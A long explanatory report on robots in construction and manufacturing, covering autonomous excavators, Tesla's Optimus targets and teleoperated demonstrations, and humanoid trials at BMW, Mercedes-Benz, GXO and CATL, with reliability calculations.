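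Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company whose founders include former Waymo engineers, adds sensors and a computer to excavators that contractors already use. According to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026), a site manager sets the plan, and a machine-learning system observes the surroundings, then plans and carries out the movements. The task differs from driving because every bucketful changes the ground that the system has to interpret next.

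Bedrock Robotics' excavators began paid work with no operator in the cab in mid-August 2026, on three projects in Texas and Nevada. The company's customers include Sundt Construction and Zachry Construction (Obando, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*). One Texas project requires moving several million cubic metres of earth, and another 1.2 million (Le Fil Robotique, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics lance ses premiers déploiements d'excavatrices sans opérateur*). In October investors put another $600 million into the company, valuing it at $4.1 billion.

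These volumes help explain why the economics differ from Hadrian's. Bedrock says it can install its equipment within a day. An excavator digging 100 cubic metres an hour would take 12,000 hours to dig 1.2 million cubic metres, so an eight-hour installation would add less than 0.1% to the working time. However, the volumes are the sizes of the projects, not the amounts that machines have dug without help.

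### Automating one step

Until recently, the most successful robots on building sites were small machines that do one repetitive job (Thibault, 2026, *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*). Dusty Robotics makes a machine that prints the building's layout on the floor to show workers where the walls go. Canvas makes one that finishes drywall, the plasterboard that lines interior walls. TyBot ties together the steel bars that reinforce concrete. According to RIBA Journal, it can work as fast as six to eight people, with one person supervising.

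Each of these machines repeats one movement across a large surface, so the set-up time is spread over a lot of work. Printing lines requires almost no contact force. Tying bars involves contact, but the bars form a regular grid and the knot is the same each time.

General-purpose robots are only beginning to attempt such jobs. In September 2026 a two-armed robot from the Chinese company LimX Dynamics assembled formwork, the mould for wet concrete, and laid and tied reinforcing bars. Gasgoo's *LimX Dynamics robots enter construction sites to "work"* (2026) describes this as a proof of concept in a scaled-down setting. The demonstration shows that one robot can use several tools in sequence, but scaling the task down removes much of the weight and reach that make the real job hard.

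### Humanoids that carry cameras

Several contractors tried humanoids on working sites in 2026, mainly to take pictures. *Japan's Shimizu tests humanoid AI robots on site* (Quirke, 2026) reports that Shimizu, one of Japan's largest contractors, is testing them because of labour shortages. At its Tokiwabashi project, a humanoid held a camera and walked a set route at one metre a second (Southeast Asia Construction, 2026). Shimizu is also training robot arms to paint by imitating workers.

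In April, the British contractor Tilbury Douglas put a humanoid named Douglas on a working site (Pattanaik 2026, *Tilbury Douglas deploys humanoid robot on construction site*). It walks around by itself, takes 360-degree pictures and compiles progress reports. According to CEA, the company expects this to save about 40 hours a month, which is roughly a quarter of a full-time job. In Japan, the camera-software company Nossa had a Unitree R1 humanoid carry a 360-degree camera around a site in September (Nossa 2026).

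These trials are useful evidence about locomotion, since a construction site is harder to walk on than a marked race course. They provide almost no evidence about manipulation, because the robots' hands only held a camera, which a four-legged robot or a worker's helmet could also carry.

Researchers in Japan have built a humanoid that can install drywall by itself, but nobody has tested it widely, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry*. McKinsey expects the first humanoids in construction to do a narrow set of simpler tasks.

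### Moving the work into a factory

Prefabrication means making parts of a building, or whole rooms, in a factory and assembling them on site. It gives robots the level floor, dry conditions, accurate parts and repeated design they need. The B1M asked whether bricklaying robots could survive competition from prefabrication.

A prefabrication factory has to pay for its building and machinery whether or not orders arrive. If those costs are $20 million a year, they add $20,000 to each home at 1,000 homes a year and $80,000 at 250. Demand for housing rises and falls sharply, which makes high volumes hard to sustain. Lorries can carry only rooms that fit on the road, and crews still have to prepare the ground, lay foundations and connect the pieces.

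Prefabrication therefore makes most sense for the parts of a house that vary least and need the most trades. FBR and AMOVEO plan for AMOVEO to build finished kitchens, bathrooms and laundries in a factory and for Hadrian to lay the walls around them on site, according to Finance News Network's *FBR Secures Binding Agreement for Robotic Wall Construction*. The partners expect to win contracts for about 200 homes within a year, but their agreement to work together is not binding.

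FBR is also offering its technology to customers with more repetitive work. Its first binding order for a robot other than Hadrian, worth A$990,000 and subject to conditions, was for a machine to weld barges.

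## Tesla's Optimus: what was promised, shown and delivered

Tesla, the American electric car maker, wants its humanoid robot Optimus to do almost any job a person can, unlike bricklaying machines and autonomous excavators, which each do one. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, expects the robot to provide about 80% of Tesla's revenue in the long run, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), an account of the shareholder meeting on 3 December. Five years after Musk announced the robot, Tesla has started a production line for it in Fremont, California. Tesla has not delivered any of the robots to customers, said how many the line has built, or published a success rate for any task.

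### From a costume to a prototype

Musk announced the robot in August 2021, when Tesla had only drawings and a dancer in a robot costume to show. He said it would take over dangerous, repetitive and boring work, and that Tesla would probably have a prototype the following year.

Tesla met that date in September 2022, when a prototype built with off-the-shelf motors walked slowly across a stage and waved. A second prototype, with motors Tesla had designed, could not yet walk, so staff had to support it. Musk said Tesla would be ready to take orders in three to five years and that the robot would probably cost less than $20,000.

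Later versions of Optimus had better hardware. The second generation, presented in December 2023, was 10 kilograms lighter and walked 30% faster, and a video showed it holding an egg. In 2024 Tesla presented a hand with 22 independent movements, twice as many as before.

### The targets and what became of them

Musk then began to predict when the robots would do useful work, and how many there would be. In April 2024 he guessed that Tesla might sell robots to other companies by the end of 2025. In June, Tesla said that two robots were working autonomously in one of its factories, and Musk expected more than 1,000 to be working at Tesla in 2025.

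The best-known target came in January 2025, when Musk told investors that Tesla planned to build roughly 10,000 robots that year. He said it would probably miss that number but would make several thousand, and he was confident that they would be doing useful things by December. A year later he said that Tesla was not using Optimus in its factories in any material way. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek described this as an admission that none were doing useful work. Musk said the robot was still in research and development, and that Tesla retired old versions as it built new ones.

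| Date | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype, probably in 2022 | A prototype walked on stage in September 2022 |
| April 2024 | Sales to other companies by the end of 2025 (a guess) | No sales by December 2026 |
| June 2024 | More than 1,000 robots working at Tesla in 2025 | None in material use in January 2026 |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 built in 2025, and deliveries to other companies in the second half of 2026 | Tesla missed both |
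| During 2025 | 5,000 built in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 | Tesla reportedly gave up the 2025 target, and was only in early production in October 2026 |
| October 2025 | Mass production to begin by the end of 2026 | Early production had begun by October 2026 |
| October and December 2026 | Production at scale around the last quarter of 2027, and deliveries to other companies around the end of that year | Not yet due |

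Longport, a financial news and trading service, reported the targets of 5,000 and 50,000, and said Musk had abandoned the 5,000 target mainly because of problems with the hand's design.

In April 2024, Musk guessed that outside deliveries of Optimus were 20 months away. In October 2026, the expected date was still 14 months away. The new date is better supported than the earlier ones because Tesla, which had only prototypes in 2024, has now built most of a factory line. To make room, it closed the part of its Fremont plant that made the Model S and Model X, and it told shareholders in its update for the second quarter of 2026 that construction for Optimus had begun there.

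### Capacity, output, deployment and work

Announcements about Optimus often mix up four quantities. A factory's capacity is the number of robots it could build in a year if everything ran as designed. Its output is the number it has built. Deployment is the number of robots placed at workstations, and useful work is what those robots get done without human help.

| Quantity | What Tesla had disclosed by early December 2026 |
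|---|---|
| Capacity | Most of a line for 1 million robots a year in Fremont, and a second factory under construction in Austin, Texas, with a long-term target of 10 million |
| Output | The first robots from the Fremont line, but no number |
| Deployment | None outside Tesla, and no number inside it |
| Useful work | No tasks completed, hours worked, success rates or interventions |

On 21 October, Tesla reported in its third-quarter results that Optimus production had started. It described the robots from the new line as the first it had made to production quality, and said its manufacturing process was good enough for a commercial product, according to *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026). *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) points out that the results gave no figures for output, orders or revenue, and that Tesla left the entry for Optimus capacity blank.

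At full speed, the Fremont line would build as many robots as the world's existing stock of industrial robots in five years, and the planned Texas line would do so in six months. Musk said that reaching the full rate in Fremont would take "a year, maybe longer", according to Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*.

Even reaching the full rate of about 20,000 robots a week within a year would be quick. Tesla has not disclosed its present rate, but if it were 100 a week, production would have to double log₂(20,000/100) ≈ 7.6 times, or about once every seven weeks.

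Output at new factories rarely grows so smoothly, and Musk has warned investors about this. On the July 2026 call, in a transcript published by AllMind (2026), he called Optimus the hardest product Tesla had ever tried to mass-produce, because every part is new. A car company can buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from established suppliers, but nobody was making the parts for Optimus. He expected output to stay low for a long time before it rose.

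In October Musk said that about 10,000 things have to go right to produce the robot, and that production can go only as fast as the slowest of them (Stanciuc (2026), in *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). As with long tasks, small failure rates compound. If each of 10,000 parts and assembly steps goes right 99.99% of the time, about 37% of robots (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) have no fault, and workers have to find and fix a fault in the rest. At 99.999%, about 90% have no fault.

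### Five demonstrations

For most of the programme's history, the public evidence of what Optimus can do has been short videos and live appearances. The table applies the five questions to the best-known ones.

| Demonstration | Who or what controlled it? | Attempts | How new were the objects and place? | Speed | What happened when it failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a shirt, January 2024 | A person, remotely | One clip | One shirt, on a fixed table | Slower than a person | No failure in the clip |
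| Sorting battery cells, May 2024 | A policy, according to Tesla | No figures | Identical cells and trays | Slow, as Tesla admitted | It could retry a missed grasp |
| "We, Robot" event, October 2024 | People, remotely, for much of it | One evening | Strangers, in a venue Tesla had prepared | Close to human in conversation | Staff stood nearby |
| Kung fu, October 2025 | A policy, according to Musk | One clip and a public appearance | Practised movements | Close to human | No failure in the clip |
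| Handing out water in Miami, December 2025 | Probably a person, remotely | One appearance | Bottles on a table | Unclear | It fell over backwards |

In the shirt-folding video that Musk posted, viewers noticed a gloved hand at the edge of the picture making the same movements as the robot's. Musk then said that Optimus could not yet fold a shirt autonomously, but that it would be able to, without needing a fixed table and a box holding a single shirt. The clip does show that the robot's arms and hands could fold a shirt when a person controlled them.

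Tesla's October 2024 event near Los Angeles was mainly to launch the Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi. Optimus robots walked among the guests, served drinks, played games and chatted. People operated them remotely, though a control policy reportedly handled the walking. Musk did not explain this on stage, and guests worked it out from the robots' fluent conversation. One robot told a guest that a human was assisting it. The evening was weak evidence of autonomy but better evidence of reliable hardware, because the robots spent hours in a crowd.

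A year later Musk posted a clip of Optimus sparring with a martial artist and said AI was in control. Two days later a robot performed at the premiere of the film *Tron: Ares*. Other companies have trained such routines in simulation, so Musk's claim is plausible. The routine requires good balance and fast motors, but the robot does not have to pick anything up.

At a Tesla event in Miami, an Optimus robot handing out bottles of water knocked several over, raised both hands to its head as if lifting off a headset, and toppled backwards. The robot would make that gesture if a remote operator took off a virtual-reality headset without first disconnecting the robot, but Tesla has not confirmed that this happened.

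The way the robot fell matters more than who was controlling it. Musk put its weight at 70 kilograms on the July call and described a broken-down robot as one that "just flopped over". If its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases

E = mgh = 70 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 550 joules

That is roughly the energy of a 6-kilogram bowling ball dropped from nine metres. A wheeled robot can stop if it loses contact with its operator, but a two-legged robot needs its motors running to stay upright, so it must have a safe way to sit or lie down.

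The factory footage is the most relevant to useful work, because it was the only one of the five in which Tesla said a policy was handling objects. A robot took battery cells one at a time and put them into the slots of a tray. Tesla said that a single network, running on the robot's own computer, controlled the movements using the robot's cameras and the sensors in its hands. Its engineers admitted that the robot was slow and still made mistakes, and said they were testing a couple of robots daily at real workstations.

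A few weeks later, in June 2024, Tesla claimed to have two autonomous robots. The claim may well have been true, but the task is close to what ordinary factory arms have done for decades, because the battery cells are rigid and identical and the tray does not move. Tesla did not give a success rate, cycle time or count of interventions, and by January 2026 it had retired those robots without replacing them with a working team.

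### The video of unscripted tasks

On the October 2026 call, Musk promised that within a month or two there would be a video of Optimus doing things nobody had programmed. 胡 reports that Musk wanted viewers to be able to trust that what they saw was what they would get, and notes that Tesla has rarely shown the robot handling objects. Musk repeated the promise in a November interview, which the Chinese newspaper 科创板日报 reported on 19 November, but he now gave two months, moving the deadline from 21 December to mid-January 2027.

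By the first week of December the video had not appeared. Tesla had published several other things in the meantime:

- A clip promoting the shareholder meeting contained the first footage of the production line, in which a robot's head moves slowly forward (奇闻风向标 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会预热视频首现Optimus机器人生产线*). It is evidence that the line exists.
- Musk presented "Groktimus", software that plays computer games by watching the screen and operating the controls. It combines Tesla's driving and robot-vision technology with Grok, the AI model from Musk's company SpaceX, according to 함 (2026), in *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속*. Tesla wants Optimus to use the same technology, but a video game involves no weight, friction or touch.
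- Tesla's British branch posted a video of an Optimus hand fitting a part into a watch, adding the last card to a house of cards and lifting a raspberry without crushing it. The Korean news site iNews24 describes it as apparently a concept video and says nobody knows the specifications of the hand in it.

The hand video advertised a display in London on 5 and 6 December, where a real Optimus waved and posed for photographs. Tesla announced no British price, order page or delivery date (Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station* (2026)).

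The promised video could still be useful if Tesla also answers the five questions. An unedited hour in which strangers choose the tasks would show more than all the earlier clips.

### The problems Tesla names

Tesla's executives have become fairly open about what is holding the robot back. In October Musk listed three obstacles, the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability, and said he expected Tesla to solve them all around the end of 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that an Optimus engineer on the call named the hand as one of the hardest parts of the hardware. Musk agreed that it was the main issue. The fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and they do not heal as skin does. A year earlier, Musk had said that the hand and forearm were harder to develop than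 the rest of the body combined. Tesla puts the hand's motors in the forearm and uses cables as tendons, a design with well-known weaknesses.

The engineer also named the custom gears, whose reliability still concerns Tesla. Tesla designs its own because the robot needs gears that are small, light and strong, and nobody sold suitable ones in quantity. A newly designed gear has no record of use, so the only way to learn how long it lasts is to run many of them until they break.

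Musk wants to be sure that the robot does not wear out after a month of use, which is a modest standard by industrial norms. A month at 20 hours a day is 600 hours, whereas a factory that paid $30,000 for a robot would need it to last for years. Robots would wear out fastest for customers who need work done around the clock, one of the first markets Musk has in mind.

Musk said that Tesla was still working through difficulties with the architecture of Optimus's AI, meaning the design of the network that controls the robot, but gave no details. Tesla also plans to replace the chip inside Optimus in about April 2027 with its new AI5, which has roughly ten times the computing power. A faster chip lets a larger network finish its calculations before the next movement is due. The robots now coming off the line therefore carry a chip that Tesla expects to replace within months.

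The other problem is data. Tesla improves its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), with recordings from customers' cars. It has no such fleet of robots, and it faces the difficulty Galbot's Wang raised about selling half-finished ones.

### From motion-capture suits to cameras

Tesla first collected training data for Optimus mainly by teleoperation. Trainers wore motion-capture suits, gloves and virtual-reality headsets, and the robot copied their movements. Each hour of data required a trained person, a suit and a working robot.

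From mid-2025 Tesla shifted towards having trainers wear helmet-mounted cameras and do the task themselves, with no robot present. This is cheaper, and it records people working at normal speed. Stanciuc mentions an October 2026 Business Insider report that trainers at Fremont were still using such helmets. Brooks has criticised Tesla's method because the recordings contain no touch data.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, described the training plan most fully on the July call. His description and what Tesla told investors in October and December together outline four steps.

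1. The model learns from internet video of people doing tasks at home and at work.
2. It learns from recordings of Tesla's own factory workers. Elluswamy compared them to the fleet of cars that supplies data for FSD.
3. A dedicated team records a relatively small number of high-quality demonstrations, which Tesla uses for fine-tuning.
4. Robots practise the tasks in simulation and in the real world, and reinforcement learning improves the policy from their successes and failures.

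Elluswamy said Tesla gave Optimus a human shape and human-like hands so that it could learn from people, which narrows the embodiment gap. In the plan's second step, a thousand workers wearing cameras through every eight-hour shift would record about two million hours a year, twice the size of Human-1M. But most of the footage would show the same few movements, so it would help Optimus much more in a Tesla factory than in a kitchen.

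### The Optimus Academy

The last step takes place at what Tesla calls the Optimus Academy. Musk said in October that Tesla needs to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise there. He compared them to toddlers, who are wobbly at first and learn by playing. Elluswamy described the method as self-play, which usually means a program learning a game by playing against itself, but for Optimus means trying tasks over and over.

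Deploying a large fleet of robots is the most direct plan for collecting the missing data. Practice greatly improved Physical Intelligence's espresso-making robot, and a fleet of 20,000 could collect Goldberg's 100,000 years of data in about six years.

The Academy has costs that a simulation does not. If one person could reset the objects for ten robots, 10,000 robots would need 1,000 people on every shift. The robots also wear out while they learn. If each hand costs $6,000 and lasts six weeks, as the press has reported, 10,000 robots would use up about 170,000 hands a year, costing roughly $1 billion. Making the hands last longer would therefore speed up AI work as well as sales.

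Tesla also expects to keep altering the hardware, which is a problem because what a policy learned with one hand only partly carries over to the next. Musk described a milder version of this on the July call when he explained why Tesla could not yet put many Cybercabs on the road. The Cybercab has a new chassis, so Tesla has to collect driving data specific to it, even though millions of its other cars already supply recordings. A new hand will need a good deal more new data than a new chassis does.

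The Academy also changes the purpose of the first large batch of robots. In January 2025 Musk expected several thousand robots to be doing useful work by the end of that year. The plan in late 2026 is for the first 10,000 to 20,000 robots to learn how to do such work.

### Whether Tesla is likely to succeed

The case for Tesla begins with manufacturing. The company delivered 486,500 cars in the third quarter of 2026 and makes motors, batteries and power electronics in volume. 凤凰网 reports that Tesla builds almost all the equipment on the Optimus line itself, and that the cost of making the robot is approaching the expected cost of a Cybercab, which sells from $29,990. Few robot companies could attempt a line of this size. If the main difficulty proves to be making a complicated machine cheaply and by the million, Tesla is better placed than almost any other company.

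Tesla also has computing power, its own chips and a great deal of money. It spent $2.76 billion on research and development across all its products in the third quarter, and 易 puts its expected capital spending for 2026 at about $20 billion. It can test robots on real jobs in its own factories without having to satisfy a customer. There it can start with the easiest tasks, change a workstation to suit the robot and have engineers at hand when something breaks.

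Elluswamy argues that Tesla's experience with cars transfers directly to Optimus. The same team builds both systems, and both turn camera images straight into control commands. He said Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles by July without supervision or a notable incident. This is respectable evidence that such a network can be made reliable in a difficult setting. But Tesla's cars, like Waymo's, avoid touching things, so their recordings don't cover handling objects, which is the hardest part of Optimus's job.

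Tesla has missed nearly every numerical target it has set for Optimus, often by years. It has demonstrated the robot to the public several times with people controlling it, without making this clear. It also publishes less about performance than competitors such as Figure and Physical Intelligence, which both publish success rates. As a result, nobody outside Tesla can say whether Optimus would do better or worse than either company's systems.

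Musk said in July that the impressive robot videos on the internet were "pre-programmed or remote controlled" and that no humanoid could do generalised tasks. Several of Tesla's own demonstrations fit that description. Two months later, Figure's trial in 30 homes weakened his claim because the robots worked without an operator, though they did only three chores. Lambert disputes Musk's claim that nobody is close to Tesla, and considers Boston Dynamics and the Chinese car maker XPeng at least as far along.

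If the AI or the hand takes longer to develop than Musk expects, Tesla will have a line that can build a million robots a year and little for them to do. Its car business is also funding the wait at a difficult time, since operating profit fell 56% in the third quarter to $718 million. Musk has warned investors that output will grow slowly at first, and 易 reports that they should not expect large sales in 2027.

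Tesla will probably be able to build many humanoids before it can give them much to do. It could publish figures at any time that might change this judgement, such as the number of robots at work in its factories, the tasks they do, their cycle times and how often a person has to step in.

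## Humanoids in car plants and warehouses

Tesla has not said what work Optimus does in its own factories, but some of its competitors have put robots in other companies' buildings. Figure's humanoids loaded parts at a BMW plant for most of 2025. Apptronik's Apollo 2 has sorted brackets for Mercedes-Benz, and Agility Robotics' Digit moves plastic boxes in a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. These deployments are better evidence than videos because the robots were given work that a customer needed done. In all three, the robot moves rigid objects from one place to another, and the companies have published only some of the information a factory manager would want.

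### What factory robots already do

Humanoids in factories compete with industrial robots, which are a mature technology. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, reports that factories installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. China installed 354,000 of them. Its car makers installed 78,900, up 38%, and its electronics makers installed 96,400. The figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body.

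The United States was the next largest market with almost 38,500 installations, followed by Japan with 36,219 and South Korea with 30,000, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

In a car plant, robot arms weld the body panels together, seal the seams and spray the paint. Modern body shops need few people for the welding itself.

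People still do most factory work. South Korea has the highest density of industrial robots in the world, with 1,066 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). The world average is 152. In car plants, much of the remaining manual work is bringing parts to the line and fitting wiring, hoses, seats and trim during final assembly.

### The jobs left to people

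Suppliers often ship parts such as brackets and screws loose in bins, because packing each one in its own slot costs money. To take a bracket from a bin, a robot has to find one that lies free of the others, reach it without hitting the wall of the bin, and avoid hooking a second bracket on the way out. Robot arms with cameras can do this for many parts, but engineers usually have to set up the system for each type of part.

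Workers also fill containers with the right parts in sequence, a job called kitting. Different versions of a car follow each other down the same line, so one car may be a diesel that needs a left-hand bracket and the next an electric model that needs a right-hand one.

Cables are difficult for robots because they have no fixed shape. A car's wiring harness is a heavy bundle of cables with dozens of branches, and it hangs differently each time a worker lifts it. The worker feeds it through holes in the body, finds each connector by touch and pushes until it clicks. This work combines the difficulties of folding cloth and plugging in a charger, and robots do neither reliably.

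Frequent product changes make automation expensive even when it is technically possible. If a company pays F for the fixtures, programming and testing of an automated workstation, and the workstation handles N parts before the product changes, the set-up cost per part is

c = F / N

Suppose setting up a robot for a job costs $200,000. That adds 20 cents to each part over a million parts, but $10 over 20,000. A worker can learn a new bracket in a few minutes, so a person is cheaper for short runs. Humanoid makers hope to reduce the setup cost by having the robot learn a new job from demonstrations at an ordinary workstation. How long a robot takes to learn a job therefore matters nearly as much as how well it does the job.

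### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure's robots worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for about 11 months. Their task was to take sheet-metal parts from a rack and place three of them on a welding fixture, with a tolerance of 5 millimetres. Conventional robot arms then welded the parts.

In November 2025 Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of operation and had helped build more than 30,000 BMW X3s. The robots handled three of the thousands of parts in each car, so the number of cars makes their contribution sound larger than it was. New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)*, a market summary from a firm that sells investor presentations, repeats the figures for hours and cars and puts the number of robots at the plant in single digits.

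Figure set three targets for the job. The robot had to complete a full cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. It also had to place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift and work the whole shift without human intervention. Figure did not publish how often its robots met these targets.

At 84 seconds a cycle, the reported 30,000 cars would have taken 700 hours, but the robots ran for 1,250 hours, or about 150 seconds per car. The extra time may have gone on waiting for the line, tests or slower work in the early months, but without a breakdown outsiders can't tell. At 84 seconds a cycle, a robot would handle about 1,290 parts in a ten-hour shift. If it only just met the 99% target, it would misplace about 13 of them, so it could reach zero interventions only by correcting every mistake itself.

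The length of the deployment is also weaker evidence than it seems. In April 2025 Fortune quoted BMW as saying that one Figure robot was working at the plant at a time, and that until shortly before, it had practised outside production hours. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, disputed the article.

Figure reported that the forearm broke down more often than any other part of the robot, because it packs motors, wiring and joints into a small space and gets rid of heat poorly. A demonstration lasting a few minutes would not have revealed the problem. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model and retired the robots that had worked at BMW. It said little about how the plant kept workers and robots apart.

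### Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz

In a newer trial, Google DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz tested the humanoid robot Apollo 2 at kitting on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. According to 凤凰网, it ran on Gemini Robotics 2.5 and Google's planning model, worked autonomously and succeeded 96% of the time.

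Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the model improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and performed only slightly worse when the robot moved to the real production line, 科创板日报 reports. If so, this is the most encouraging result of the trial, because a few weeks is quick for a new factory job and most policies do much worse in a new place. But Cardenas's company sells the robot, and neither company has published the success rates before and after the move.

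Google calls the trial a proof of concept. It has not disclosed how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how the robot's speed compared with the pace of the line, according to 凤凰网. 虎嗅, a Chinese business site, adds that Google has not reported how often humans took over. The site argues that recovery from faults, maintenance costs and return on investment will decide whether a robot stays in a factory.

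Google also does not say whether the 96% refers to single brackets or full containers. If a container holds ten brackets and each has a 96% chance of being right, about 66% of containers come out right (0.96¹⁰). If 96% of containers come out right, the success rate per bracket is about 99.6%.

### What a 96% success rate means

Google has not given the robot's speed, but if it picked 60 brackets an hour, for example, and the 96% success rate applied to single brackets, it would fail 2.4 times an hour, or about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. At 99.9%, it would fail about once every 17 hours.

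| Success rate per pick | Failures in an 8-hour shift (480 picks) | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 10 minutes |
| 96% | 19 | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 5 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 17 hours |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 167 hours |

The effect of the 19 failures depends on how long each takes to fix and whether it stops the assembly line. If a person spends two minutes on each, the robot needs nearly five minutes of help an hour, and one person could look after at most 12 robots. If each failure stopped the line for a minute, the line would lose 4% of its output, which no carmaker would accept. Kitting is a sensible first job for a robot because it usually happens beside the line, with some finished containers in reserve, so a short delay need not stop production.

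Dropping a bracket is less serious than delivering the wrong one, because the robot can detect that its hand is empty and try again. A wrong bracket may go unnoticed until a worker tries to fit it, or even later.

The 96% is also an estimate from a limited number of attempts. For a robot that succeeded in a share p of n attempts, statisticians can calculate a 95% interval, a range that will contain the true rate in about 95% of such trials. One good formula is the Wilson interval:

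[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The table applies it to three possible sizes of the Mercedes-Benz trial.

| Result | 95% interval for the true rate | Failures in a 480-pick shift |
|---|---|---|
| 48 of 50 | 86.5% to 98.9% | 5 to 65 |
| 480 of 500 | 93.9% to 97.4% | 12 to 29 |
| 4,800 of 5,000 | 95.4% to 96.5% | 17 to 22 |

With 50 attempts, the result would fit a robot that needs help anywhere from every seven minutes to every hour and a half, which is why the missing number of attempts matters so much. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and in a factory they often aren't. One batch of oily or bent brackets can cause a run of failures, so a trial that ends before such a batch arrives will overstate the robot's reliability.

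Even a perfect record leaves some doubt. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives

f ≈ 3 / n

A robot that has made no mistake in 50 attempts may still fail up to 6% of the time. To support a claim of a 99.9% success rate, it would need 3,000 attempts without a failure, which would take 50 hours at 60 attempts an hour. Figure's robots at BMW loaded 30 times as many parts as the 3,000 needed, but Figure released only the totals. A complete log of their failures would be stronger evidence about reliability than any humanoid maker has yet published.

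### Digit at GXO

Digit, made by Agility Robotics of Oregon, is a two-legged robot with backward-bending knees and simple grippers instead of fingered hands. In June 2024 GXO agreed to a multi-year contract to pay for Digits as a service in a warehouse that handles Spanx clothing in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Wheeled robots carry plastic boxes, known as totes, around the building. Digit lifts each tote off a wheeled robot and puts it on a conveyor.

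A paying customer is good evidence that the robot does something useful, although neither company has published the price. In November 2025 Agility announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there, an average of about 270 per weekday over the 17 months since the contract. If a person takes 15 seconds to move a tote, one worker could have moved 100,000 in about 417 hours, or ten and a half 40-hour weeks. The robots may not have worked every day, and Agility has not said how many hours they ran, how fast they worked or how often people had to help.

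Digit works in an area that people stay out of. This keeps the two-legged robot from falling on someone when it loses power, but it takes up floor space and rules out jobs that require working next to people.

| | Figure at BMW | Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz | Digit at GXO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Put sheet metal on a welding fixture | Sort brackets into containers | Move totes from wheeled robots to a conveyor |
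| Duration | About 11 months | Not published | In service since 2024 |
| Units handled | Over 90,000 parts | Not published | Over 100,000 totes by November 2025 |
| Cycle time | 84 seconds for three parts (required) | Not published | Not published |
| Success rate | Over 99% (required) | 96% | Not published |
| Interventions | Zero per shift (required) | Not published | Not published |
| Separation from people | Little published | Not published | Robot has its own area |

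### Atlas at Hyundai, and a battery plant in China

Hyundai, which controls Boston Dynamics, has the largest announced plan after Tesla's. In January 2026 it said that Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid, would start sorting parts into sequence at its car plant near Savannah, Georgia, in 2028 and move on to assembling components by 2030. It also planned a factory able to build 30,000 robots a year. Atlas can lift 50 kilograms and change its own batteries. CBS's *60 Minutes* had filmed a test in which an earlier Atlas sorted roof racks at the Georgia plant.

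Hyundai has allowed two years between the announcement and the first regular job, and it has chosen nearly the same job that Mercedes-Benz chose. Its plan is more cautious than any target Musk has set for Optimus. Hyundai's union in South Korea responded that it would not allow a single Atlas robot into the company's plants without an agreement.

In a Chinese trial, robots are doing one of the cable jobs. CATL, the world's largest maker of electric-car batteries, said in December 2025 that robots named Xiaomo were plugging test connectors into finished battery packs at its plant in Luoyang. Workers had done this by hand, with a risk of high-voltage shocks. Xiaomo, which has a human-like upper body on a wheeled base, has to adjust for packs that arrive slightly out of place and ease off when a cable is under strain. CATL reported that more than 99% of connections succeeded and that the robots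 kept up with skilled workers. The task is harder than moving totes, and the success rate is higher than at Mercedes-Benz, but CATL, like Mercedes-Benz, did not publish the number of attempts.

Humanoids are slow, and their makers seldom discuss it. One exception is UBTech, a Shenzhen company whose Walker humanoids have worked in several Chinese car plants. It told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its latest model was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain jobs, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. It was aiming for 80% by 2027. At 30%, a customer would need more than three robots to replace one worker on a shift, even without breakdowns.

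### Legs, wheels and fixed arms

Humanoids have to compete with other machines as well as with people. According to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, they need to meet industrial requirements for cycle times, energy consumption and maintenance costs.

Wheels have most of the advantages on flat floors, which warehouses and factories already have because forklifts need them. A wheeled robot stays upright without power, uses almost no energy to stand still, and can carry a heavier battery. Legs are useful on stairs and kerbs, and a walking robot can step sideways in a narrow gap or lean back against a heavy load. None of the tasks in the table above clearly requires legs.

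Stretch, Boston Dynamics' wheeled warehouse robot, is a good comparison for Digit. It unloads boxes from lorries with one large arm that has suction cups. The logistics company DHL says Stretch can move up to 700 boxes an hour, and agreed in 2025 to take 1,000 more of the robots. At that top speed, one Stretch would move 100,000 boxes in 143 hours. Digit picks totes off small wheeled robots instead of unloading lorries, but both robots lift a box and set it on a conveyor.

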